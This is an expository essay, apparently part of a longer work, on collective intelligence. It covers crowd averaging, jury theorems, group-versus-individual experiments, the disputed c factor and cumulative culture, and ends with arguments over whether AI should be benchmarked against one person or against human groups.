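The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. Suppose three people estimate a quantity at 40, 60 and 80, and the true value is 55. Their mean is 60, so the group is off by 5 and its squared error is 25. The individual errors are −15, 5 and 25, and their squares average 291.7. The estimates lie 20, 0 and 20 away from their mean, so the variance is 266.7. Subtracting the variance from the average individual squared error gives 291.7 − 266.7 = 25, which is the group's squared error.

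This works for any set of numbers. Each person's error is the gap between the estimate and the mean, plus the gap between the mean and the truth. When we square these sums and average them, the cross terms cancel because gaps from a mean add up to zero, which leaves the variance of the estimates plus the squared error of the mean. A variance can't be negative, so the squared error of the group mean is never larger than the average squared error of the members. But it can easily be larger than the best member's. If a fourth person joined with an estimate of 56, the mean would move to 59, and her estimate would be closer to the truth than the group's.

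Pooling fails when people err in the same direction. If each of the three estimates were 30 higher, the variance would still be 266.7, but the group would be off by 35. Adding more people with the same bias, such as people who had all read the same misleading article, would not help. Talking before estimating can also make the group less accurate. If all three defer to the confident person who said 80, the group's squared error rises from 25 to 625.

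The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the equivalent result for votes in 1785. His jury theorem applies to a choice between two answers, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority. For eleven voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that at least six are right is

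Σ C(11,k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(11−k) ≈ 0.75, for k from 6 to 11

where C(11,k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of eleven. With 101 such voters the figure is about 98 per cent. The theorem also works in reverse. Eleven voters who are each right only 40 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 25 per cent of the time, so voting makes them worse.

Independence matters as much as competence. If eleven voters are each right 60 per cent of the time but always agree, their majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. The gain from voting together disappears even if only five of them copy a sixth, because those six are a majority on every question.

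### Dividing cognitive labour

When people divide cognitive labour, they work on different questions, whereas pooling gives everyone the same one. Each person contributes specialised knowledge or a partial result, and together they produce a plan, product or proof that no member could have produced alone and that perhaps no member fully understands. Much of the advantage comes from how short a career is. If a project needs ten specialities that each take five years to learn, one person would need 50 years of training before starting work, but ten people could start after five.

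*Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, by the organisational psychologist Anita Woolley, classifies group work by how much the members depend on one another. People who write separate chapters of an edited book hardly depend on one another. Workers on an assembly line depend on whoever comes before them. In the most demanding kind of work, members keep adjusting to each other, and nobody can trace the result back to one person's contribution. One of her examples is a hiring decision in which many people know different things about the candidate.

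Groups can also divide a problem when nobody knows which approach will work. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this point about science in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose ten chemists want to make a compound, and exactly one of two methods can succeed. Method A has a 60 per cent chance of being the right one, and method B has 40 per cent. Each chemist who tries the right method has a 30 per cent chance of getting it to work. Any chemist who wants the best personal chance will choose A, but if all ten do so, the chance that anyone succeeds is

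0.6 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 0.58

If six try A and four try B, it rises to

0.6 × (1 − 0.7⁶) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7⁴) ≈ 0.83

The group does better because four of its members each make a choice that looks like a mistake for them. They will do this only if someone persuades them, if their hunches differ, or if they want the credit for a method that fewer rivals are using.

Divided work tends to fail where the parts meet. If five specialists handle a job in turn and each passes it on correctly 95 per cent of the time, the job succeeds only 77 per cent of the time. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported thruster impulse in pound-seconds while the navigators' software expected newton-seconds, although each team could do its own calculations. The number of possible connections between members also grows faster than the group, from 45 pairs among ten people to 190 among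 twenty.

Differences between specialists are useful, but they make it harder to agree on a plan. According to Woolley, teams whose members think in very different ways, some in words and others in images or spatial layouts, have trouble agreeing on a strategy. Teams with moderate differences scored highest on her tests of collective intelligence.

### Mutual criticism

People in a group criticize one another's reasons for rival answers, and the group adopts whichever answer survives. Unlike a vote, this lets one person with the right answer overturn a mistaken majority.

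This kind of exchange is central to the argumentative theory of reasoning, which the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber set out in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011). They argue that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and judge others' attempts to persuade them. This would explain why people who reason alone tend to look for support for what they already believe and settle for weak arguments. In a discussion, that bias does less damage and even saves effort, because each side makes the best case for its own view and leaves its opponents to look for flaws. People are usually more demanding when they judge someone else's argument than when they produce their own.

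A well-known card puzzle illustrates the effect. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break the rule. In an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998), 9 per cent of students who worked alone got it right, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six.

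If 9 per cent of people can solve the puzzle alone, only about 40 per cent of groups that size should include someone who can. More groups than that succeeded, so some must have worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start. The comparison is rough because the 9 per cent comes from only 32 people, but other studies of this puzzle have found similar rates for people working alone.

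Criticism depends on disagreement. When all members of a group start with the same view, they give each other more reasons for it and often become more extreme. Criticism also works best when a correct answer is easy to recognise once someone explains it, as with the cards. In a dispute over whom to hire or how a war will end, no short argument settles the matter, so the most confident or senior person may win. Mercier and Sperber's claim about evolution is harder to test than the claim about performance. Someone could accept that groups find flaws better than individuals do and still think reasoning evolved for planning alone.

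### Do groups beat their best member?

In 1964 Barry Collins and Harold Guetzkow proposed the term "assembly bonus" for a group performance that exceeds what either the most capable member or the members' combined contributions could achieve. The idea had little direct evidence until 1989, when Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black tested it with real university exams. Students answered multiple-choice and true-or-false questions alone, then immediately took the same test again as a group. Both marks counted towards their grades, so they had a reason to try hard. Of 222 groups, 215 scored higher than their best member.

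Scott Tindale and James Larson (1992) objected that total scores don't show where the gain comes from. Suppose Amir gets questions 1 to 7 of a ten-question test right and Beth gets questions 4 to 10. Each scores seven. If they score eight together, they beat their best member but still miss two questions that one of them got right alone. Tindale and Larson compared groups with a standard called "truth wins", under which a group gets a question right whenever at least one member did. (The organisers of ARC-AGI-2 credited their human panel in much the same way.) In the question-by-question analysis, the groups never reached that standard. Mark Stasson and Scott Bradshaw (1995) also found a bonus in total scores but not on individual questions.

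The exam groups beat any one member by combining what their members knew, but they did not create knowledge that all of them lacked. This still matters when choosing a human baseline, because an AI that matches the best student in the class may not match five classmates with different gaps. But the critics were right that an exam like this gives little evidence of new insight, and multiple-choice questions leave little room for it.

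Groups have done better on problems that take several steps. Patrick Laughlin, Erin Hatch and colleagues (2006) asked people to work out a code in which ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9. On each trial, participants proposed a sum in letters and saw the answer, also in letters. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone, and they proposed more complex sums. Pairs did only as well as the better of two people working alone. Each step in such a problem depends on earlier ones, so members can build on an idea or catch an error before it affects later steps.

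### Process loss and hidden profiles

Groups that could do well often don't. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner put this as

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

where process loss comes from poor coordination or weak motivation. Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins (1979) separated the two by asking students to shout as loudly as they could. Six people shouting together made 36 per cent of the noise that they should have made according to their solo efforts. When blindfolded students with headphones only believed that five others were shouting with them, each reached 74 per cent. They had no one to coordinate with, so the missing 26 points reflect reduced effort. The other 38 points came from problems such as badly timed shouts.

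Groups have trouble with intellectual tasks such as brainstorming, much as they do with shouting. People who brainstorm aloud together usually produce fewer distinct ideas than the same number working separately, partly because only one can speak at a time and the others forget or drop ideas while they wait. Woolley also recommends that people work relatively independently on such tasks.

Coordination can fail even when everyone is polite, hard-working and well informed. In a hidden-profile task, the group's combined facts show which choice is best, but the facts each member holds favour a worse one. Suppose three people are choosing between two candidates. Anna has six strengths and Ben has four. Everyone knows all of Ben's strengths, but each person knows only two of Anna's, with no overlap. All three see four strengths in Ben and two in Anna, so they would vote unanimously for the wrong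 candidate. They can find the right answer only by telling each other what they know.

Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) ran an experiment of this kind, in which groups of four students chose a student president from three candidates. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate, but only 18 per cent did when the researchers divided the information to create a hidden profile. About two-thirds of students who had all the information chose the best candidate before any discussion, so one fully informed student was more likely to choose the best candidate than a group of four who each had part of the information.

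Discussion mostly goes over what everybody already knew, partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each member in a group of four has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one person comes up half the time, while a fact known to all four comes up 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). People also tend to argue for the choice they arrived with, and they trust a fact more when someone else confirms it. A review of 65 such studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups with full information.

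Groups can reduce this loss if members know who is expert in what and ask the right person. When staff at a hospital meeting ask the pharmacist about drug interactions, they don't rely on the subject coming up by chance. But such arrangements take time to set up, and most laboratory groups are strangers who meet for an hour.

### Is there a general intelligence of groups?

Some groups might suffer less from these problems than others, whatever the task. But a group that is good at brainstorming needn't be good at working out which member knows the right answer, as Woolley explained at a workshop described in the National Academies' *New Directions in Assessing Performance Potential of Individuals and Groups* (2013). To test whether some groups do better across tasks, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*,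 applied Spearman's method to groups.

In their first study, 40 randomly assembled groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, judged a moral problem, planned a shopping trip with limited resources and typed a text together. They then played draughts against a computer. Scores on any two of the first five tasks correlated at 0.28 on average. One common factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for 43 per cent of the variance, and the next factor for 18 per cent. Groups with a higher c also did better at draughts, with a correlation of 0.52. The members' average intelligence, tested separately, correlated with the draughts score at only 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

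The second study used 152 groups of two to five people, gave some of them more tasks, and used a different intelligence test. The first factor explained 44 per cent of the variance and the next 20 per cent. The final task was to design a house, garage and pool under strict building rules. Among 63 people who did it alone, intelligence correlated with performance at 0.33. Among groups, members' average intelligence correlated with performance at 0.18, which was again not significant, but c predicted performance. The difference between 0.33 and 0.18 could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

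A figure such as 43 per cent sounds larger than it is. If every pair of k tasks correlates at r, the first factor accounts for a share of

(1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

With five tasks and no correlation between them, the share is still 20 per cent. With a correlation of 0.28 it is 42 per cent, close to the figure that Woolley and colleagues found. When they used a method that leaves out what is specific to each task, the share fell to 31 per cent in the first study and 35 per cent in the second. The same arithmetic applies to intelligence tests for individuals, so the comparison with the g factor is fair, though the correlations are modest in both cases.

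Across both studies, c correlated with members' average intelligence at 0.15 and with the highest individual score at 0.19. A correlation of 0.15 means that average intelligence accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in c. The correlations are low partly because the groups were assembled at random. Individual intelligence scores usually have a standard deviation of 15 points, but the averages of random groups of three have a standard deviation of only about 9, so the groups didn't differ much in average intelligence.

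Woolley and colleagues found closer links with how people behave towards one another.

- Social sensitivity, averaged over the members, correlated with c at 0.26. The researchers measured it with a test in which people judge what someone is feeling from a photograph of the eyes.
- Uneven turn-taking correlated with c at −0.41, so groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower. Only some of the groups wore the badges that recorded this.
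- The proportion of women correlated with c at 0.23, largely because the women had scored higher on the eyes test.

Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c. When the researchers considered all three of the listed factors together, only social sensitivity remained statistically significant in the groups with data on all three. These are correlations, so a group may also share the talking more evenly because the work is going well. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a study of pairs, notes that many people score near the top of the eyes test, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

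### The dispute over the c factor

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six published samples and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was weak, mainly because the factor explained little of the performance on many of the tasks. In Woolley and colleagues' first study, for example, it accounts for about 53 per cent of the variation on the visual puzzles and 48 per cent on typing, but only 13 per cent on moral judgement and 10 per cent on brainstorming, based on the loadings listed in *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021). Crede and Howardson also suspected that some groups had hardly tried. A group that doesn't try will do badly on everything, which makes scores on unrelated tasks rise and fall together.

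Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that Crede and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence on the tasks, and that the data did not support the pair's explanation in terms of members' effort and ability. Rowe and colleagues report that the c factor explained about 30 per cent of the variance in an average group task, well below a recommended minimum of 50 per cent, but that a g factor taken from an established intelligence test for individuals did no better. Rejecting c for this reason alone would therefore mean rejecting much of the evidence for g as well.

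Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, accepted that one factor underlies group performance but argued that this factor is simply the members' intelligence. They ran three studies with 106 groups in Britain and India. Members' average IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups, compared with about 2 per cent in Woolley and colleagues' data.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of this gap. Bates and Gupta's groups did word and pattern problems similar to those in individual intelligence tests. In Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), *High-performing teams*, members' average IQ also correlated with the group's score on a single task, pattern puzzles, at 0.69. Groups of clever people are good at intelligence tests, but they may have less of an advantage when they have to type a document together without overwriting each other's lines. Researchers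 could better test this explanation by giving individuals and groups matching versions of the same tests, as Rowe, Hattie and Munro recommend.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) has the largest body of data, combining 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence, which predicted performance on tasks outside the test. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), measures of how well a group collaborated were about twice as important as individual skill for predicting collective intelligence. These measures cover how much effort members put in, how they organise the task and whether the right people do the right parts.

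This is good evidence that the original correlations were not a chance result from 192 groups, but it is a weaker answer to the critics. Woolley co-wrote the analysis, and Rowe, Hattie and Munro point out that it included only her team's own studies, which used the team's own online tests, and left out other published work, most of which had reached different conclusions. The collaboration measures also come from records of the same sessions in which the groups earned their scores, so it isn't surprising that the measures and scores correlate.

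Among the samples that Rowe, Hattie and Hester reviewed, every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the c factor succeeded, and every independent attempt partly or completely failed. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, by Woolley's collaborators, found a first factor that explained 49 per cent of the variance for groups that met in person and 41 per cent for groups that only typed to each other. Barlow and Dennis found no such factor in groups that communicated by computer. In LSE's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, they concluded that a group's performance depends more on the task and on how members communicate than on their intelligence.

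Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. One covered new problems and the other relied on vocabulary. Neither predicted how well the groups ranked equipment for surviving on the moon. The researchers also report no significant link with turn-taking, social sensitivity or the proportion of women, but with only 29 groups, this is weak evidence that no link exists. The correlation between social sensitivity and the groups' total score was 0.27, almost the same as the 0.26 that Woolley and colleagues reported. The turn-taking result fits the original theory less well, because groups with uneven conversation did slightly better.

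Groups that do well on one task do tend to do well on others. Of the 171 correlations that Rowe, Hattie and Hester collected, 163 were positive, including many from independent research teams. It is much less certain that a single factor explains these correlations. Woolley's own account is now more complicated. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) found that the same 22 studies fit a model with separate factors for a group's memory, attention and reasoning. Other researchers, cited by Rowe, Hattie and Munro, found one general factor for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles but several for open-ended ones such as planning and creative work.

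Members' intelligence may still matter. Rowe, Hattie and Hester found an average correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on later group tasks, compared with 0.06 for members' average IQ. But the IQ figure comes from only five samples, and earlier reviews of other research on groups had put it at 0.28. Social sensitivity probably helps a little, and the evidence on turn-taking is too limited to support a firm conclusion.

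Even if the c factor were beyond dispute, it would not show that groups can do what individuals can't. Like g, it gives only a relative ranking, so a group could come first out of 40 and still score lower on the puzzles than its cleverest member would alone. *Collective intelligence in teams*, a review of the field, treats research on the c factor and on "synergy" as separate lines of work. Experiments that give the same problem to individuals and groups, such as Laughlin's on code-breaking, are better evidence than any value of c for choosing between a person and a group as the baseline for an AI.

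## Whether collective intelligence is a different kind of capability

Some writers conclude from group successes like these that collective intelligence differs in kind from anything one person has. If they are right, comparing an AI with one person misses the most important part of human ability. Others think a group is just a slow and clumsy way to combine brainpower that one large mind could have. Both sides use "different in kind" loosely, and it can mean at least three things.

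- Unpredictability: nobody can work out how well a group will do from its members' individual scores.
- Irreducibility: no single mind with the same total resources, such as memory, computing power and time, could match the group.
- Missing skills: groups depend on abilities that tests of one person or one AI system don't sample.

These claims need different evidence, and people can accept one and reject another. An engineer may believe that one machine could in principle replace any team and still think today's tests don't adequately measure teamwork.

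### Predicting a group from its members

Unpredictability is the easiest to show. Kitcher's ten chemists do much better as a group when some of them switch to the less promising method, although each is as skilled as before. Stasser and Titus's student groups did far worse when each member held only part of the information. Nobody could have predicted from the members' test scores which groups would do better.

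How well members' individual intelligence scores predict their group's performance depends on the task. They predicted it strongly in Bates and Gupta's studies, where groups solved problems like those in individual intelligence tests, but very weakly in Woolley and colleagues' studies, where groups also had to plan and type together.

But this sort of unpredictability is common and not very mysterious. A builder can't tell whether a wall will stand from the strength of each brick, but she can if she also has the plan. In the same way, anyone who knows which chemists chose which method can calculate the group's chances exactly. Nothing in the research on groups supports the stronger claim that performance stays unpredictable even to someone who knows the members' abilities, what information each of them has and how they communicate. Finding out how well five analysts work together does require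 testing them together, but the same is true of the players on a football team or the parts of an engine.

### How culture outgrows the individual

Much of the case that collective intelligence can't be reduced to individual intelligence comes from history. Nobody who started with wild grass and bare hands could work out how to make a decent loaf of bread in one lifetime. The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello compares culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. Somebody improves a hammer, others copy the improvement accurately enough to keep it, and the next generation starts from the better hammer. Chimpanzees also invent techniques, such as cracking nuts with stones, but there is little sign that these improve over the generations. Tomasello argues that apes have less trouble inventing techniques than copying them faithfully and teaching them.

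Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues (2007) tested part of this idea by giving the same non-verbal tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as following a reward hidden under a moving cup or judging which dish held more food. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated way to open a tube or using someone's pointing to find a reward. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent of the physical trials right. On the social trials, the children got about 74 per cent right, and both ape species got about half as many.

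The comparison was not quite even, because a human ran the tests and only the children were dealing with their own species. The children had also spent two years around people who pointed at things and named them. Still, a general handicap of this kind should have hurt the apes on the physical tasks too. The result suggests that small children begin without a large lead in reasoning about objects but with a lead in learning from others, which later gives them access to everything else.

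This is good evidence that current tests leave out some skills, but it also shows that an examiner can test individuals for them, since Herrmann and colleagues tested each child alone. For example, an examiner could ask an AI system to pick up a colleague's method from one demonstration, or to explain a job well enough that a novice can then do it. The ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI don't include teaching or working with others, but a revised definition could. These skills are missing because of how the tests were chosen, which doesn't make collective intelligence a different kind of capability.

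#### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls a population that shares ideas a "collective brain". He and Michael Muthukrishna argue that its rate of innovation depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they learn from one another and how much they differ. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich illustrates this with two imaginary tribes, the Geniuses and the Butterflies. Each Genius has a 10 per cent chance of making a certain invention in a lifetime and one friend to learn from. Each Butterfly has a 0.1 per cent chance and ten friends. In both tribes, learning from a friend who has the invention works half the time.

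If q is the share of people who end up with the invention, a is the chance of inventing it alone and n is the number of friends, q settles where

q = a + (1 − a) · [1 − (1 − q/2)ⁿ]

The first term counts the inventors, and the second counts those who did not invent it but learned it from at least one friend. This gives 18 per cent for the Geniuses and 99.9 per cent for the Butterflies, although a Genius is a hundred times as inventive as a Butterfly.

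The result depends heavily on how well people learn. If each attempt to learn from a friend works only 5 per cent of the time, the Geniuses fall to about 10.5 per cent and the Butterflies to 0.2 per cent. Having many friends helps only when knowledge passes between them accurately enough, which is Tomasello's point about the ratchet.

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of group size in the laboratory, using a computer game. They showed people how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then let them play in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and learn from one another's attempts. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep making both tools. But more contact isn't always better. Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) found that when everyone in a group could see everyone else's work, people copied the current leader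 and variety disappeared. Groups of the same size with only partial contact reached complex solutions that the fully connected groups never found.

A third experiment bears more directly on whether a group can hold knowledge that its members lack. Derex and colleagues (2019) asked people to adjust four weights on the spokes of a wheel so that it would roll down a track faster. Each person had a few tries, and the next person in a chain of five saw the previous person's last results. The wheels got faster along the chain because people kept whatever worked. But people late in the chain understood the physics no better than those at the start, as tested by asking them which of two wheels would be quicker.

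These experiments lasted minutes or hours and had one score to improve, measured by a computer or a stopwatch. They show that improvements can accumulate without understanding, but they can't show how much of real technology arose that way. A physicist who understood the wheel would also have set the weights correctly on the first try.

#### The Tasmanian case

Henrich's best-known historical example is the loss of technology in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists find bone tools in older Tasmanian sites but not in recent ones. When Europeans arrived, the perhaps 4,000 islanders had a much smaller toolkit than Aboriginal people across the strait. Henrich (2004) argued that the population had become too small to maintain difficult skills. The islanders were as clever as anyone else, so testing individuals would not have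 revealed the cause.

In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few get lucky and do better. The average skill of N people changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β · (0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original and β is how widely the copies vary. Skill grows only if N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577). When α is seven times β, the threshold is about 620 people. When a skill is harder to copy and α is nine times β, it is about 4,550, so a population of 4,000 would keep the first skill and slowly lose the second. Because N enters through its logarithm, each doubling of the population adds the same amount, 0.69β, to the gain per generation.

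Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) rejected this explanation. They argued that such models link population to cultural complexity only under implausible conditions, and that their predictions conflict with archaeological and ethnographic evidence. For instance, everybody on an island probably could not learn from its best toolmaker, since people in many small societies learn mostly from parents and other relatives. People may also stop making a tool because they no longer need it. Henrich, Derex and others replied that later models reach similar results from different assumptions, and that laboratory experiments support them.

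Comparisons between societies don't settle whether population size controls how quickly people build up techniques. Michelle Kline and Boyd (2010) counted the kinds of tools that ten Pacific island societies used to gather food from the sea, and found 13 on Malekula, with 1,100 people, and 71 in Hawaii, with 275,000. But Kenichi Aoki (2018) set out to explain why the number of tools doesn't correlate with population among hunter-gatherers. Tasmania is weak evidence for a general rule about population size, because it is a single case with several possible causes. Both sides of the dispute accept that people build up techniques that none of them could have invented alone.

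### The argument applied to AI

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), the sociologist James Evans and two colleagues at Google, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, argue against using one person as the measure. They write that it is unclear what "human scale" means, because human intelligence is "already a collective property, not an individual one". In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate without anyone having to reconstruct all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan over longer periods than any member could. Large language models learn from the written output of all this, so they continue that accumulation. On this view, the next leap will come from many AI agents and people working together, and planning for one giant mind is a mistake.

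One of their examples is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. They say the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". The wheel experiment makes such cases believable, since people can run and improve a procedure they don't understand. But the example doesn't rule out that one larger mind could have kept the accounts and also understood the economy.

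Their history also oversimplifies the evidence. They say that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups and not with the difficulty of the habitat. But Alex DeCasien and colleagues (2017) compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet, not group size, predicted brain size. The brains of human ancestors also roughly tripled in size over about three million years, which is an upgrade to individual hardware even if social life was one of its causes.

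"Collective property" can mean that people acquire their abilities from others, or that the abilities belong to the group. A violinist owes her technique to teachers, composers and instrument makers, but an orchestra can audition her against another violinist and hire the better player. If the phrase means only that abilities come from others, it is still sensible to compare an AI with one person, since both take the test after learning from others, the person through education and the AI through training.

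In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, first published in The Conversation, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) call comparing AI with human intelligence "a category error". They argue that no scientist or artist works alone and that even language is a collective achievement, whereas AI systems process information in isolation and don't cooperate or negotiate meaning. They see no evidence that machines can take part in the collective side of thought, and conclude that talk of AI surpassing human intelligence is more hype than insight.

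Their first point is a fair warning against treating an exam result as a comparison with humanity, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. If AI outperformed every individual lawyer, law firms would face a serious competitor whether or not the comparison was philosophically proper. The claim that AI systems work in isolation describes a chatbot that answers one user, but developers now build systems in which agents pass work to one another and check it. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also say that studies consistently show groups outperforming their most capable members when diversity and coordination are present. That record looks much less consistent in light of Tindale and Larson's analysis of exam groups and the many brainstorming groups that do worse than people working alone.

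In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) turn the argument into a forecast that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model". This requires only that a good group of agents can outperform any one of its members. It doesn't depend on irreducibility, because it would still hold if somebody could later build a single model that did as well as the group.

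Two of these writers, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, also weaken the boundary between individuals and groups in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*. They call intelligence "fundamentally social" and trace it through a series of mergers, from molecules to cells to many-celled animals. They note that a human mind comes from some 86 billion neurons working in parallel. If a brain is already a society, a single mind is a group whose members communicate exceptionally well. That makes groups important, but also harder to call different in kind from individuals. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika also say that AGI may already be here, since AI models approach or exceed individual human skill at a growing range of tasks.

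*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) more bluntly doubts that AI agents will become collectively superintelligent simply because humans achieve more together. Groups can also be collectively stupid, which might cancel out their collective intelligence. The essay cites the falling returns on investment in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. Process loss and hidden profiles support the general point, but science could also be slowing because its remaining problems are harder.

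### Civilisation or the brain

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, had already argued in 2017 that intelligence grows in civilisation rather than in the brain. His essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* argued against Good's idea that a clever enough machine would design still cleverer ones. Chollet pointed out that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one small language, never read a word and achieved little by today's standards. He held that most human intelligence now lies outside the skull, in books, tools and institutions. In his view, no individual could build an AI greater than a human mind, though civilisation may do so over a long time. That AI would be one more contributor to civilisation, no more able than any of us to build its own successor.

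Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped start the field of AI safety, answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He pointed out that Chollet's argument depends on the premise that no single agent can get much further on any problem than civilisation gets with great effort. That premise is false in its general form. People had built up knowledge of Go in books, records and schools over many centuries, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules and played against itself, surpassed all of it in three days. Anyone who thinks building AI is an exception has to explain how it differs from Go.

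One possible difference is that Go has a perfect simulator. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself and know for certain who had won each one. A medical researcher has no such simulator and must wait to see whether patients recover. Yudkowsky's example therefore shows that one system can replace a long cultural record where it can test ideas quickly and with few resources. It is weaker evidence about fields where results arrive slowly. As Chollet could point out, AlphaGo Zero was built by a large company drawing on centuries of mathematics, but a machine that needed a civilisation to build it may still outperform that civilisation once it is running.

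Yudkowsky's second example was a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of players who discussed their moves in an online forum, with four chess masters to guide them. MIRI's reply takes this as a sign that human brains don't combine very efficiently, because speech is slow. But it was only one game, and the world team chose moves by voting, which is just one way to organise a group. Kasparov's win shows that thousands of weaker players together didn't match him, but not whether they played better as a group than the best of them would have alone.

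Chollet also pointed out that people with very high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that humans differ very little from one another compared with how much minds could differ, and that we can't judge from the cleverest chimpanzee whether humans can walk on the Moon. This is a good reply to the claim that individual intelligence has a low ceiling, but it leaves open how much of the progress from chimpanzees to the Moon landing was due to brains and how much to the culture that brains made possible.

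*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technological artefacts. A modern engineer has far more techne than an equally intelligent Roman.

#### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky had debated a version of this question in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, on the blog they both wrote for. Hanson held that the ability to share and accumulate innovations set humans apart. Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, but human power has grown enormously, and it grew faster as populations and trade expanded. He therefore expected AI to improve similarly, through many small advances that competing teams would buy, sell and copy. Yudkowsky held that the crucial event was a change in brain design. Chimpanzees raised in human homes are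 surrounded by human culture but still don't learn engineering. He thought a single project might find a comparable improvement in AI design and pull far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson and Yudkowsky each had a point that the other's account must explain. Human culture required a better brain, since apes can't take part in it, but the brain wasn't enough by itself, since people in the Ice Age had no steam engines. For AI, the main question is whether most of a system's power comes from its design, which one laboratory could discover and keep, or from its accumulated content, which is costly to gather and easy to spread. Today's language models partly support both views. They owe most of their knowledge to text that millions of people wrote, as Hanson would expect. But they extract it with fairly simple and general learning methods, and a few laboratories lead the field, which is closer to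 Yudkowsky's picture than to an economy of thousands of specialised tools.

### Could one fast mind do the work of a group?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways a system could far exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are compared with other animals. Bostrom thought each could eventually build the others, so the differences would matter most at the start.

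There is a simple argument that speed can substitute for numbers, which would make irreducibility false. Suppose a computer program could do the thinking of each of a hundred engineers. A machine that could run one of them at a hundred times human speed could instead run all hundred in turn, a moment each, and deliver their messages as it went. By the end of the day it would have the same design as the group. It would need enough memory for all hundred engineers, but so does the group. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky makes the related point that it matters little whether we think of a computing system as a hundred agents or one, if from outside it pursues goals coherently.

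The claim that collective intelligence can't be reduced to individual intelligence fails in principle for machines whenever a single machine already contains everything relevant. The claim still holds for people, because nobody can run a colleague's brain in their own head.

The argument doesn't apply to every fast mind. One person sped up a hundred times has a hundred times the working hours but still only one education and one set of blind spots. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) measured this limitation by asking people questions such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, then asking each person to guess again. Averaging one person's two guesses gave about a tenth of the improvement that a second person's guess would have given, or about a third if the second guess came three weeks later. To gain a group's advantages, a fast mind needs some internal variety,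 which some researchers think the internal debates of reasoning models provide.

#### Waiting for the world

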